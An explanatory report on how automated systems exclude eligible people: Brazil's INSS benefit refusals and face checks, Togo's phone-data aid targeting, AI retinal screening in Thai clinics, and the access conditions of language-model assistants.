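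People appealed 5.3% of the automatic refusals made in 2021 and 5.8% of those made in 2022, compared with 7.2% of manual refusals in 2022. CGU saw a warning in the rise in the number of appeals against automatic refusals, from 10,915 to 50,464, but automatic refusals had themselves risen from about 204,000 to 870,000. The lower appeal rate for automatic refusals in 2022 may mean that people had less to complain about, or that they filled in the form again instead. Someone who doesn't know which answer caused the refusal also has little to put in an appeal.

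The court also gave INSS 180 days, until September 2025, to stop granting or refusing benefits without a proper record in its task-management system. The internal auditors found two maternity claims from April 2025 that had a decision but no application on file, so nobody could check what the women had answered.

### The June 2026 ruling on low pensions

On 10 June 2026 the same court ruled on a different fault, which affects people whose claims succeed. Grupo JML's *TCU identifica falhas em sistema de concessão automática de benefícios do INSS* (2026) summarises the decision. When the software grants a pension, it counts only the periods of work that CNIS marks as valid. It ignores periods with a problem, such as a missing date, and does not ask the claimant to fix them. A person can therefore receive less than they have earned without learning why.

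A claim that is granted with too small a pension is not counted as a refusal, and INSS's indicator counts it as closed automatically. The internal auditors compared 60 automatically granted retirement pensions with the estimates Meu INSS had shown people when they applied. In 29 cases the pension was lower than the estimate, in 11 of them by more than 500 reais a month. The largest gap was between an estimate of 5,776 reais and a pension of 2,539.

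The estimate counts all the periods in CNIS, including doubtful ones, so some of the higher figures would have overstated the amount due. But the auditors also found periods that documents might have confirmed, such as time in elected office or work recognised by a labour court. Their report mentions one finished review, which raised a pension from 3,096 to 3,333 reais.

The court ordered INSS to pay the undisputed amount at once and formally tell claimants about any problem in their record that could increase the amount if fixed. This seems better than withholding the whole pension until someone corrects the register, since the claimant has money to live on in the meantime. INSS has 180 days to make the change, which gives it until 7 December 2026 if the period is counted from the day of the ruling.

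The order does not cover refusals. A similar rule for them would require INSS, before refusing a claim, to name the answer or missing record at issue and give the claimant a chance to correct it. INSS's existing rules already required something close to this for the rural workers with pending years.

### A face match against the electoral register

INSS also introduced an identity check that some pensioners could not pass. Many Brazilian pensioners take out payroll loans, which lenders collect directly from the monthly benefit. After a scandal over unauthorised deductions from pensions, INSS blocked benefits from being used for new loans unless the pensioner unlocked them. To unlock them, pensioners had to match their face in Meu INSS against a photograph held by the Superior Electoral Court, which keeps the register of voters.

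The electoral register must have looked like a convenient source of photographs, because voting is compulsory for most Brazilian adults. But Brazil's constitution does not let foreigners register to vote, so a foreign resident who has worked and paid contributions there for decades can draw a pension and still have no photograph for the software to compare. A more accurate face-matching model would not have solved this problem, which differs from India's face checks, where a match can fail because the photograph on file is old.

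Two foreign pensioners complained to the Ministério Público Federal, the federal prosecution service. One had taken out payroll loans before without difficulty. INSS told her to register her face with the electoral court, which she could not do as a foreigner. Staff at her local branch said they could do nothing, and she was advised by phone to wait in case INSS introduced a procedure for foreigners. The other woman had been a victim of the unauthorised deductions. When she complained through the government's website, she received instructions meant for Brazilians. She also wrote that the authorities had temporarily excused foreigners from the face check. The exemption did not help her, because passing the check was the only way to unlock the loan.

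On 16 June 2026 the prosecutor Ana Letícia Absy issued *Recomendação nº 10/2020* (Ministério Público Federal, 2026), a formal recommendation to INSS. It quotes a technical note in which INSS accepts most of the facts. INSS confirmed that unlocking depended exclusively on the electoral register, and that neither its branches nor its phone line could do it manually. It had planned other ways for people to prove their identity, but the work had stalled after changes in senior management.

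INSS argued against letting staff unlock loans by hand in the meantime, because this would bypass controls meant to prevent fraud. The concern is reasonable, since a dishonest clerk or someone with a forged identity card could take out a loan in a pensioner's name and leave the pensioner to repay it. Foreign pensioners need protection from this too, as the second complainant's experience shows. Fraudsters might also target the route with the weakest check.

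The argument is weaker as a reason for having no alternative at all. A 2026 law already allows pensioners to authorise a loan with a fingerprint, a certified electronic signature or several separate proofs of identity, none of which requires the electoral register. The Federal Police hold the photographs and fingerprints they collect from foreign residents for the migrant identity card. INSS could restrict a manual route to people with that card, ask a second official to approve each case and delay the loan for a few days while it notified the pensioner. Andhra Pradesh's pension and wage payments are some evidence that fraud can fall even when officials have an override, although a thief can take more at once from a bank loan than from a week's wages.

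The recommendation asked INSS to do the following:

- within 30 days, let staff at every branch unlock benefits for foreigners after checking original documents in person
- within 30 days, present a plan to connect Meu INSS to the police's migration database, with the work to take no more than six months
- within 20 days of introducing the new routes, publicise them in English, Spanish, French and Haitian Creole

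The manual route is the most urgent of these because it requires no new software. The link to the police database would be a more lasting fix, but it would still exclude anyone whose police record was missing or wrong.

The recommendation does not bind INSS, but the prosecutor warned that she could take legal action if it did nothing. INSS had 20 days to say whether it would comply, so its answer was due on 6 July 2026. The manual route was due ten days later, and the six-month deadline for the police link falls at about the end of the year. INSS's records should show how many foreign residents have unlocked a benefit since July, and how many of them had to go to a branch to do so.

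## Choosing aid recipients by phone data in Togo

When Covid-19 reached Togo in March 2020, the government had no record of who was poor comparable to the national register of jobs and contributions that Brazil's benefits agency uses. It chose recipients for its rural emergency payments using voter records, satellite images and a model that estimates living standards from phone use. The model missed 53% of the poorest phone users in the areas it covered, fewer than the government's other options would have missed. About the same share of the poorest phone users there never registered successfully, and neither figure includes people without a phone.

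### How Novissi chose recipients

Togo's emergency programme, Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewé language), began on 8 April 2020, soon after lockdown orders stopped many people from working. To apply, people dialled in to a text menu that works on the most basic phone. Each applicant needed a SIM card and a voter card, though several people could register their SIM cards on one shared phone. The electoral roll, which dated from late 2019, gave each voter's home area and occupation. At first the programme paid people in and around the capital, Lomé, who worked informally, for example as hairdressers or taxi drivers. Women received about $22.50 a month and men $20 through mobile money accounts, which are held with a phone company. About 510,000 people received payments in this phase.

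The government then partnered with the charity GiveDirectly to reach poorer people in the countryside. In *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe how they helped the government choose first the places and then the people.

To identify the poorest areas, the researchers used public wealth estimates that a machine-learning model had produced from satellite images, one for each 2.4-by-2.4-kilometre square. The model was trained on household surveys from neighbouring countries. The researchers averaged the estimates within each of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units, giving more weight to squares with more people. The government opened the programme to voters in the 100 poorest cantons.

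To choose people within those cantons, the researchers needed examples of richer and poorer phone users. In September 2020, interviewers phoned people whose call records suggested they lived there, and obtained 8,915 usable interviews. The researchers used the answers to calculate a proxy means test, which estimates a person's daily consumption from 12 facts about their household and possessions.

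Togo's two phone companies supplied records of who had called or texted whom, when and through which mast. The researchers turned these into around a thousand measures for each subscriber, such as the share of calls made at night, and used machine learning to find which combinations went with a low score on the proxy means test. The model could then estimate the consumption of any subscriber who had made a call or sent a text between March and September. Registered applicants with an estimate below $1.25 a day qualified. According to slides by Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, the programme paid 140,000 people in rural Togo.

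The model's training data came from phone users who answered a survey. Only 35% of the sampled numbers led to a completed interview. The researchers gave more weight to the kinds of subscribers who were less likely to respond, but weighting could not add people without phones to the data.

### Comparison with other methods

The rural programme had enough money for 29% of the people who registered, so Aiken and colleagues calculated how many of the poorest 29% each method would miss. For this programme, they used the phone survey and treated the proxy means test as the true measure of who was poor. They also simulated a national programme, using a 2018–19 household survey that had measured consumption in full.

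| Method of choosing recipients | Poorest missed, rural programme | Poorest missed, simulated national programme |
|---|---|---|
| Phone model | 53% | 50% |
| Poorest prefectures (40 larger districts) | 61% | 55% |
| Poorest cantons | 67% | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Informal workers (Novissi's original rule) | 78% | 76% |
| Farm workers | 59% | 48% |
| Lottery | 70% | 71% |
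| Index of possessions | 70% | 46% |
| Proxy means test | not tested | 37% |

According to the study's abstract, the phone model reduces exclusion errors by 4–21% compared with choosing recipients by area. These reductions are relative, so a drop from 67% to 53% counts as 21%, although it is 14 percentage points. In the national simulation, the phone model's advantage over choosing cantons was only two points.

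The phone model made 9–35% more exclusion errors than methods that need a full social registry, a database of every household's circumstances, which Togo did not have. The 37% for the proxy means test is a best case because the researchers built and evaluated the test on the same survey, and such tests become less accurate as they age.

All these figures leave out people without phones. Everyone in the rural phone survey had one, and the national simulation kept only the 4,171 households, out of 6,171, whose numbers matched the phone companies' records. Households that gave interviewers a phone number consumed $2.56 per person a day on average, compared with $1.75 for those that did not. The researchers restricted the analysis this way because nobody without a phone could receive the money under any of the methods. The 53% error rate therefore applies to a group that was better off than the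 poor as a whole. J-PAL's *Using machine learning and mobile phone data to improve the speed*, a summary of the research, notes that mobile payments would miss the roughly 15% of households without a phone. The share was 23% in rural areas.

The researchers also tested the model for unfairness to particular groups and found that it did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. The test compared only heads of household with matching phone numbers, so it could not detect the gap in phone ownership between men and women. In rural Togo, 71% of men owned a phone, but only 33% of women did.

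### Who dropped out before the model's decision

Aiken and colleagues identify six requirements for getting the money and estimate how many people met each one.

| Requirement | Share who met it |
|---|---|
| Being on the electoral roll | 83–98% of adults |
| Having a SIM card and access to a phone | 50–85% |
| Having used that SIM card in the preceding months | 72–97% of registrations |
| Trying to register | 35–46% of voters in eligible areas |
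| Completing registration | 72% of those who tried |
| Being correctly identified as poor by the model | 47% of the poorest phone users |

The range for voters is wide because estimates of Togo's adult population differ. The national statistics agency's estimate implies that 98% of adults were on the voter roll, and the United Nations' estimate implies 83%. The range for phones runs from 50%, the share of rural people who owned one in 2018–19, to 85%, the share of all households with at least one.

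The SIM card had to have been used already because the model estimated consumption from phone history. About 27% of the SIM cards that people registered in November and December 2020 had no outgoing calls or texts from March to September. Some people had probably bought a card to apply or used a spare one. They had followed the instructions, but the researchers had no phone history for them.

The menu had five questions, but registration took four attempts on average. About 69,000 of the 245,454 subscribers who tried never succeeded. Aiken and colleagues point out that registering required basic reading and digital skills.

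Multiplying the shares in the table would give a misleading total, because the same person may fail several requirements. *Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data Can Improve the Targeting* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2021), a working-paper version of the study, therefore traces the poorest 29% of people in the phone survey through each step. Of every 100 of these people, almost all had a voter card, 60 tried to register, 47 succeeded and 29 had a phone score low enough to qualify.

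So 71 in 100 missed out, 53 of them before the model's prediction mattered and 18 because of it. This split depends on the order of the steps. If the model had screened all 100 people first, it would have missed 53, and registration would then have removed another 18. Among poor phone users, registration and the model's errors were about equally large problems. Fixing either one completely would have raised the number reached from 29 to 47.

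Prerequisites matter more once people without phones are included. In rural areas, 77% of households had a phone. If the same share of poor rural households had one, and those with phones fared like the people in the survey, the number reached would fall from 29 to 22. If the share was instead 50%, the rate of phone ownership among rural individuals, the number would fall to about 14. Both estimates are rough. They could be too low because ownership had probably grown since 2018–19 and people could share phones, or too high because poor people were less likely to own one.

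The programme's records show only some of these losses. The registration log includes the 13 people in 100 who tried to register and failed, and the 18 whom the model turned away have scores. The system has no record of the 40 who never tried, or of anyone without a phone.

### How prerequisites combine

Suppose that a service requires a card, a phone and a signal, and that 90%, 80% and 70% of entitled people have them. If having one makes no difference to the chance of having another, the share with all three is

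0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504,

or about half.

As in the earlier example of a service with five requirements, the true share depends on how far the gaps overlap. It can be as low as 0.4 (1 − 0.1 − 0.2 − 0.3), if nobody lacks more than one thing, or as high as 0.7, if everyone without a card also has no phone and everyone without a phone also has no signal. In general, if the shares for n requirements are p₁ to pₙ, then

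max(0, p₁ + … + pₙ − (n − 1)) ≤ share with everything ≤ min(p₁, …, pₙ).

Overlap pushes the share towards the upper limit, but it also concentrates the refusals on fewer people. Suppose each of three services requires a different one of the three things. There are 60 refusals per 100 people however much the disadvantages overlap. Without overlap, 60 people each lose one service. With complete overlap, 10 people lose all three, 10 lose two and 10 lose one.

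In Togo, the model was more likely to identify the poorest phone users as poor if they had registered for the programme. About 47% of the poorest phone users registered successfully, and the model could identify about 47% of the whole group as poor. If the two were independent, 22% would have received the money, but 29% did. Among those who registered, the model identified 61%. Aiken and colleagues suggest that poor people who register may also tend to have low phone scores, or that the model may work best for the kinds of people who hear about the programme and manage to register.

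In either case, the people who had not registered were harder for the model to identify. It would have picked out only about 18 of the 53 in every 100. Unless the researchers had also improved the model, helping everyone through the menu would have brought money to only a third of the people helped.

### Tests in other countries

In a study in southern Bangladesh, phone data did much worse than household surveys. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) measured the consumption of 5,006 households in Cox's Bazar district and compared several methods of finding the poorest 21%. A survey-based proxy means test found 52% of them and the phone model found 32%. Residents who met to pick out the poorest households in their neighbourhood found 26%, and a lottery would have found 21%. GiveDirectly, which ran the cash programme with the government, writes that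 phone targeting "matched survey-based methods". The study does not support this, since even a simple index of possessions found 40%.

Only 4% of households in Cox's Bazar had no phone, and on average they were no poorer than the rest, so a missing phone was a much weaker sign of poverty there than in Togo. The neighbourhood meetings were about 12 percentage points more likely to choose households headed by widows or widowers than otherwise similar ones, while the phone model did not favour them. In a later survey, more people called the meetings fair than the phone method, although the researchers had told them almost nothing about how the phone method worked.

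Scoring one more phone user costs almost nothing, whereas screening a household with a proxy means test cost about $1.25 in Bangladesh and typically costs $4 elsewhere. The researchers estimated how much good each method would do with a fixed budget, counting money as more valuable to poorer people. The proxy means test did much more good in Bangladesh, and the phone model did slightly more in Togo. When they applied these results to the aid budgets of 95 countries, phone data were the better choice in 10. In another 19, the better choice depended on whether they used the Togo or the Bangladesh figures. The Togo calculation probably overstates the benefit of phone data, because it again leaves out households without a matching phone number, some of which a proxy means test would have found.

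The method's accuracy also varies widely between countries. Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues ran the same analysis on data from four countries in *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (2026). The correlation between predicted and actual wealth, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.59 in Togo, 0.44 in Côte d'Ivoire, 0.42 in Malawi and 0.20 in Afghanistan. Part of the model's accuracy came from distinguishing towns from countryside. Among rural people alone, the correlation in Togo and Côte d'Ivoire was between 0.32 and 0.37.

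Phone data poorly predicted who was short of food, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.17. This is a serious limitation in an emergency, when the people who most need help may be those who have just lost their income rather than those who have been poor for years.

The low Afghan figure comes from a small sample of rural households in one province, and phone data look better there on a different test. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, reports how well several methods separated "ultra-poor" Afghan households from others. The phone model scored 0.68, compared with 0.73 for possessions and 0.71 for consumption. The score is the chance that a method ranks a random ultra-poor household as poorer than a random other household, so guessing would score 0.5.

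### Whether accuracy declines with age

People's circumstances and phone use change over time. In Togo, an up-to-date model reached 51% of the poorest people in a sample whose phone records went back to 2019. A model built from 2018–19 data and applied to old phone records reached 44%, barely more than the 43% reached by choosing the poorest prefectures. The old records contained no data on 21% of the people in the 2020 survey, because their numbers had not been on the network in 2019. The test left these people out, but a real programme using those records would have had no scores for them.

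The evidence from Haiti is harder to interpret. *Time Is (Not) Money* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert, 2024) uses data on the possessions of 505 phone users in 2018 and again in 2021. The correlation between the 2018 model's predictions and actual wealth fell from 0.44 to 0.37 on the later data. The abstract says that the old model performed 15–30% worse than a new one, but in the results table the new model did worse than the old one, with a correlation of 0.32. The old model may have had an unfair advantage, because it was trained on the same 505 people. Even so, the model's age can't be the whole explanation. Phone records may have become less informative, perhaps because of the pandemic or because people had moved their conversations to apps such as WhatsApp, which call records do not capture.

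The Haitian study gives clearer evidence of who drops out of phone data. The researchers could match 1,129 people to phone records for the first period but only 505 for the whole study, and wealthier and better-educated people were more likely to remain. A programme that relies on a long phone history will therefore tend to lose poorer people first.

### The case for phone data in an emergency

Aiken and colleagues recommend using phone data mainly in crises when a government's records are missing or out of date, and do not argue that it should replace household surveys or community selection. Togo's last census was from 2011 and had no information on wealth, and it was impractical to send interviewers to every household during a pandemic. The phone survey finished in October 2020, and the rural programme began in November.

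The government's main alternative was to pay people in the poorest prefectures or cantons until the money ran out. Not counting people who would have been missed at registration, choosing by prefecture would have reached 39 of every 100 of the poorest phone users and choosing by canton 33, compared with 47 for the model. Waiting for a full registry would have left all of them without help during the lockdowns.

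This defends the model well but the phone requirement less well, since all these options shared it. Paying by mobile money reduced face-to-face contact during the pandemic, but the researchers themselves recommend other ways to register, including manual enrolment, and a way to appeal.

A programme can also treat the lack of a phone as a sign of need. In one test on Afghan data, *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022) ranks households without phones first for aid. This would suit Togo better than Cox's Bazar, where such households were no poorer than others. In Togo, someone would have had to take cash or SIM cards to these households. The budget was fixed, so each household added would also have taken a place from a phone user, and the programme would have needed a way to find the poorest households without phones, such as asking village leaders.

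The emergency defence also weakens with time. Togo planned to create a national ID system and a social registry in 2022. A working registry would make it possible to use methods that missed 37–46% of the poorest in the national simulation, compared with 50% for the phone model.

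## Diabetic eye screening in Thai clinics

Between 2018 and 2020, clinics in Thailand tried a Google model for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. It found more of the serious cases than local specialists did. But during a field study, it gave no result for more than a fifth of the photographs nurses took, because the images weren't clear enough. A patient's chance of getting a usable photograph depended partly on the lighting in the clinic.

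### How the model grades a photograph

Diabetes can damage the small blood vessels in the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. This damage, called diabetic retinopathy, can cause blindness, which early treatment can often prevent. Thailand's health ministry aims to screen 60% of people with diabetes every year. MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020) reports that the country had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists. Meeting the target would mean 13,500 patients a year for each specialist.

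Before the trial, nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere. *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (Beede, Baylor and colleagues, 2020) found that nurses typically emailed normal-looking pictures in batches covering several weeks, and got answers one or two weeks after sending them. MIT Technology Review reported waits of up to ten weeks, which presumably include the time before the batch was sent. Most nurses felt able to recognise an abnormal eye, but not to judge how serious the disease was.

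Google's system could in principle give a result in less than ten minutes. *Performance of a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Algorithm in India* (Brant, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes the same system's use in Indian clinics. Its developers built it with more than 130,000 retinal photographs. The system gives each new photograph one of five grades, from no retinopathy to "proliferative", the most advanced stage. It also looks for signs of macular oedema, a swelling that threatens central vision. The Indian clinics refer anyone with at least moderate retinopathy, signs of oedema or an eye the system can't grade.

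The developers choose how strong the signs must be before the model reports disease. In an early test on American photographs, the model caught 90.3% of the cases that needed referral at one setting and correctly cleared 98.1% of the rest. At a more sensitive setting, it caught 97.5% but cleared only 93.4%. A separate threshold determines how clear a picture must be for the model to grade it. Raising this threshold should reduce mistakes, but more patients leave without a grade. Brant and colleagues write that Google set it to favour accurate grading, and that each institution could in principle adjust it.

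### Room lighting, slow uploads and extra trips

*Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center* (Beede, 2020) describes fieldwork in which a team regularly visited 11 clinics in the provinces of Pathum Thani and Chiang Mai over eight months. They watched nurses screen patients and interviewed them about the work.

The camera photographs the retina through the pupil, which shrinks in bright light, so a picture taken in a bright room can come out dark. Lighting varied between the clinics, and MIT Technology Review reports that nurses often worked in poor conditions while photographing dozens of patients an hour. The model was trained largely on high-quality scans. Its developers might have predicted many of the refusals by testing it on dimmed and blurred pictures before launch.

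The system also ran on remote servers, so the clinic had to upload every photograph. One nurse said patients had been waiting since 6 a.m., and staff could screen only ten of them in the first two hours. At that pace, an eight-hour day would cover 40 people. *AI-enhanced rapid diagnostic testing platform for mass opisthorchiasis screening*, a paper on liver-fluke screening that summarises the Thai study, reports that clinics usually screened 30 to 200 people per screening day. Clinics held only two to eight such days a month, so it would have been hard to make up for a day with a bad connection.

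When the system rejected a picture, staff told the patient to see a specialist at another clinic on another day. For someone without a car or paid leave, that could mean a long journey and losing a day's wages. Nurses found these referrals especially frustrating when they thought the eye looked healthy, and some spent time retaking or editing pictures to get them accepted.

### Who pays for a cautious threshold

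Refusing a poor picture is a reasonable safety measure, because a dark patch can hide a damaged vessel and a mistaken all-clear could send home someone who needs treatment. A picture may also be poor because something else is wrong with the eye. *Real-World Evaluation of AI-Driven Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in Public Health Settings*, a 2025 study that included a health centre in Moga, India, found cataracts in 21 of the 50 eyes that human graders there could not assess. The patients with cataracts probably needed to see a doctor anyway.

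In effect, the system was designed to grade clear pictures and refer all other patients to a specialist. This serves all patients well if clinics can usually take clear pictures and referred patients can reach a specialist. Many more patients have to travel from poorly equipped clinics than from those with a good camera and a dark room, and they may also be the people who can least afford the trip.

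The share of images the model rejected in the Thai trial ranged from 8% to 39%, according to Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* (2026). This range probably reflects differences between clinics. If so, the same model was about five times as likely to reject a patient's image at the clinic with the highest rate as at the one with the lowest.

Some of the rejected photographs were probably good enough for a doctor. Brant and colleagues had American ophthalmologists examine one photograph from each of 4,537 Indian patients. The system had rejected 947 of these photographs (20.9%), while the ophthalmologists found only 596 (13.1%) impossible to grade. The ophthalmologists could therefore read at least 351 (37%) of the photographs the system had rejected.

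Beede's team changed the Thai trial's rules so that a rejected picture no longer automatically sent the patient to a specialist. Instead, a specialist reviewed the picture with the patient's medical records and decided whether the journey was necessary. This lets the specialist override the quality check without the patient having to travel. The reviews needn't take up much of the time that automation saves. If the system rejects 21 pictures in 100, specialists have to look at 21 instead of 100.

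Other developers have handled poor pictures differently. *Customizing AI‐based screening with real‐world data* (2025) compares two commercial systems, IDx-DR and RetCAD, on the same 1,716 patients. IDx-DR could not analyse the pictures of 438 patients (25.5%), and another 133 lacked the pictures it needed. RetCAD scored all 1,618 patients who had any pictures, but recommended excluding 134 eyes because of poor quality. A score with a warning gives a nurse something to pass on to a specialist, though a busy clinic might ignore the warning.

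A system can also accept nearly every image and still perform poorly. The system in Moga accepted 99.5% of eyes, including almost all those that human graders had rejected, but caught only about a quarter of the cases of macular oedema. Poor image quality doesn't seem to explain the missed cases, which apparently came from eyes that the human graders could assess.

### Accuracy over all patients

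Suppose that nurses photograph 100 patients, the system refuses 21 and it grades the other 79 with 95% accuracy. The number who get a correct result is

0.79 × 0.95 × 100 ≈ 75.

If the system refuses 21 of 100 cases and grades the other 79 with 95% accuracy, about 75 get a correct grade, four get a wrong one, and 21 get none. The 95% figure covers only the graded cases, so it would be the same at a clinic where the system refused 39 and was equally accurate on the rest.

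| Patients refused, out of 100 | Correct grade | Wrong grade | Accuracy on accepted pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 87 | 5 | 95% |
| 21 | 75 | 4 | 95% |
| 39 | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The same calculation can reveal gaps between groups of patients. In the Indian sample, the system refused 32.5% of pictures from people over 60 and 14.9% from younger people. If it graded the remaining pictures with 95% accuracy in both groups, about 64% of older patients and 81% of younger ones would get a correct grade. An auditor who compared only the accuracy of the grades would miss this gap.

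These calculations assume one picture per patient, but a clinic that refers anyone with a single unreadable eye will refer more people. If the system rejects pictures of 21% of eyes, the share of patients with at least one rejection is 21% if both eyes always fail together, and about 38% if they fail independently. But the Indian clinics took up to three photographs per eye and, if all of them failed, used drops to widen the pupil. Some patients with a rejected picture in the sample may therefore also have had a usable one.

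Developers can also raise the reported accuracy by refusing more of the difficult pictures. A hypothetical lenient version of the model that grades all 100 patients might get 88 right. The strict version refuses 21 patients and gets 75 right, so it matches the lenient one only if 13 of those 21 (62%) reach a specialist and get a correct diagnosis. The strict version could still be the better choice even if fewer than 62% of refused patients do so, because a wrong all-clear is worse than a refusal, which at least tells the patient that she needs another examination. Choosing between the two versions therefore requires knowing how many refused patients make the journey to a specialist, as well as the accuracy on accepted pictures.

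In a trial in Rwanda, 51.5% of people attended their referral after an immediate AI-supported result, compared with 39.6% after delayed human grading, according to *The AI-Augmented Ophthalmologist for chronic ocular diseases*, a 2026 review. Faster results evidently help, but almost half of the people who got an immediate result still didn't attend.

Researchers have often left refused images out of their results. Rahmati, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence improves follow-up appointment uptake for diabetic retinal assessment*, cite a review of work in low- and middle-income countries in which nearly 31 studies had excluded them. An earlier test of Google's model on Thai photographs, *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019), analysed 25,326 gradable images. Brant and colleagues list 29,985 images for that study, so the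 analysis seems to have left out about 15% of them. Excluding these images is fair when testing how well a model recognises disease, but not when testing how well it will serve a clinic.

### Results of the Thai trial

The fieldwork took place alongside a larger trial, described in *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Ruamviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, The Lancet Digital Health, 2022). Nine primary care sites used the system between December 2018 and March 2020, and 7,651 patients were eligible for the analysis. Regional retina specialists checked every image as a safety measure. The researchers then compared the model's and the specialists' readings with those of a separate expert panel.

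The model was 94.7% accurate in detecting retinopathy or oedema that threatened sight, and the regional specialists were 93.5% accurate, a difference that could be due to chance. The model caught 91.4% of these cases and the specialists caught 84.8%. Both correctly cleared about 95% of the other patients. For people with usable pictures, the model was at least as good as the specialists and much faster.

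The accuracy figures leave out ungradable images, and the trial excluded anyone whose eyes the nurses could not photograph at all. Clinics referred 2,412 patients (31.5%) to a specialist, but this total includes referrals for ungradable images and poor eyesight as well as signs of disease.

In *Artificial intelligence deployment in diabetic retinopathy*, a commentary published with the trial, Yuan and Lee (2022) argue that some of the system's expected benefits remained unproven, such as patients being more likely to attend a referral they receive on the spot. They also point out that slow internet and problems with cameras and operators had no validated solutions, and that a patient might have no specialist to go to. Later research from outside Thailand supports the expected improvement in attendance. It includes the Rwandan trial and LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes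 access sight-saving eye care* (2026), which reports that people who had AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely to attend follow-up appointments. It is less clear whether patients are as likely to travel when told their picture couldn't be read as when told they have signs of disease.

### Screening in 2025 and 2026

Google licensed the model to companies in India and Thailand in October 2024. MobiHealthNews' *Google licenses AI diabetic retinopathy model to partners in India, Thailand* reports that the partners still had to obtain local approvals and that the Thai company, Perceptra, planned to work with the health ministry to bring the model into public hospitals. *Google and Perceptra partner for 1 million AI screenings* (Wang, 2025) promises about a million free screenings in poorly served Thai communities over ten years. That is about 100,000 a year, while screening 60% of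 Thailand's 6 million people with diabetes would take 3.6 million. Even when screening is free, patients who have to go elsewhere may still pay bus fare and lose wages.

By March 2026, clinics in India, Thailand and Australia had used the model for more than a million screenings, according to *Google Research at The Check Up* (Hassidim and Chou, 2026). They say patients can get a diagnosis in as little as two minutes, but don't give the share of patients whose pictures the system refused. In November 2026, the Thai health ministry and the drug company Bayer announced an apparently separate plan for AI retinal screening, with a target of 4 million people (*สธ.-ไบเออร์ ดัน AI คัดกรองโรคจอประสาทตา*, press release carried by Sanook, 2026).

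Newer equipment can remove some of the conditions that caused trouble in the Thai clinics. A system that runs offline doesn't need to upload pictures, and a handheld camera can go to a village that has no eye clinic. But handheld cameras can make the problem of poor picture quality worse. *Evaluating a Deep Learning Diabetic Retinopathy Grading System* (2022) cites a drop of about 20% in the share of gradable pictures when field workers use handheld cameras without widening the pupil. *Diagnostic accuracy of handheld fundus photography* (2022) notes that Thailand's national programme has traditionally used tabletop cameras. Switching to handheld ones could spare many people the journey to be screened, but more of them could have to travel afterwards because their pictures can't be graded.

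Researchers in Liberia have tested an offline system in an ordinary outpatient department, where eye specialists are scarce. *Real-world validation of an AI-based non-mydriatic fundus camera* (2026) reports how well the system detected disease among participants with gradable pictures. To learn how many patients the system could serve, a clinic would also need to count those without a gradable picture.

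## What language-model assistants take for granted

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next. A user can ask one of them about a rash without a retinal camera or a trained nurse, but her country, phone, documents and connection affect whether she can ask at all. The advice may also assume that she can reach a pharmacy or has a bank account. The companies publish most of their conditions for access, but the assumptions in the answers are harder to find because they vary from one conversation to the next.

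### Countries, phones and identity documents

In June 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Supported Countries* listed most of Africa, including Ethiopia, Sudan and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Anthropic's April list, *Where can I access Claude?*, left out those three countries, along with Afghanistan, Mali, Somalia and Yemen. Ethiopia and the Congo together have more than 200 million people.

To open a Claude account, a person must enter a code sent by text message to a mobile number from a supported country. Landlines and internet phone numbers don't work, and Anthropic's *Verify your phone number* says there "isn't a way to skip this step". One number can verify three accounts, so a fourth person sharing the phone can't open one. OpenAI's *What does phone verification look like?* says that ChatGPT users generally don't need a phone number, although developers need one for their first API key,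 which lets their own software use OpenAI's models. In 12 countries, including India, Nigeria and Pakistan, the code can come through WhatsApp instead of by text. Both companies use phone checks to prevent abuse, but OpenAI's practice suggests that a large service can do without them for most users.

Anthropic also asks some users for identification. *Identity verification on Claude* requires an original government photo ID, and possibly a live selfie taken on a phone. Photocopies, digital IDs and temporary paper IDs are not accepted. A Ugandan who has yet to collect her new national ID card could fail this check unless she had a passport or another valid ID. People who fail can try again or ask Anthropic to review their case.

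OpenAI uses identification to check age. Its *Age prediction in ChatGPT* explains that software uses signals such as conversation topics and times of use to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. An adult it misjudges can keep using ChatGPT with the restrictions for teenagers, or verify her age with a selfie or an ID. In Italy, the check is compulsory. According to OpenAI's *Why am I being asked to verify my age?*, people there who miss the deadline can have their accounts deactivated, though they can recover them by verifying later.

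OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that using a payment method from an unsupported country will get a user blocked. A migrant living in a supported country could therefore lose the service by trying to pay with a bank card from her unsupported home country.

According to Google, the Gemini app needs a Google account, an internet connection and a phone with at least 2 GB of memory running Android 10 or later. In June 2026 Android Authority reported that a lighter version, Gemini Go, was replacing the older assistant on basic Android phones. Gemini Go also needs 2 GB. Google's more advanced Gemini Intelligence features need 12 GB.

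### How training can produce these defaults

A language model learns mostly from text on the web, and people with good internet connections write most of that text. Roy and Roy (2026) report in *Structural Silence* that Bengali speakers make up about 4% of the world's population but that Bengali accounts for less than 0.5% of web content. About half of web content is in English. Language is only a rough guide to what a model has learned about a place, since people also write about Bangladesh in English. But if a question about a fever doesn't mention where the patient lives, the model's most likely answer will suit the kind of people who have written most about fevers.

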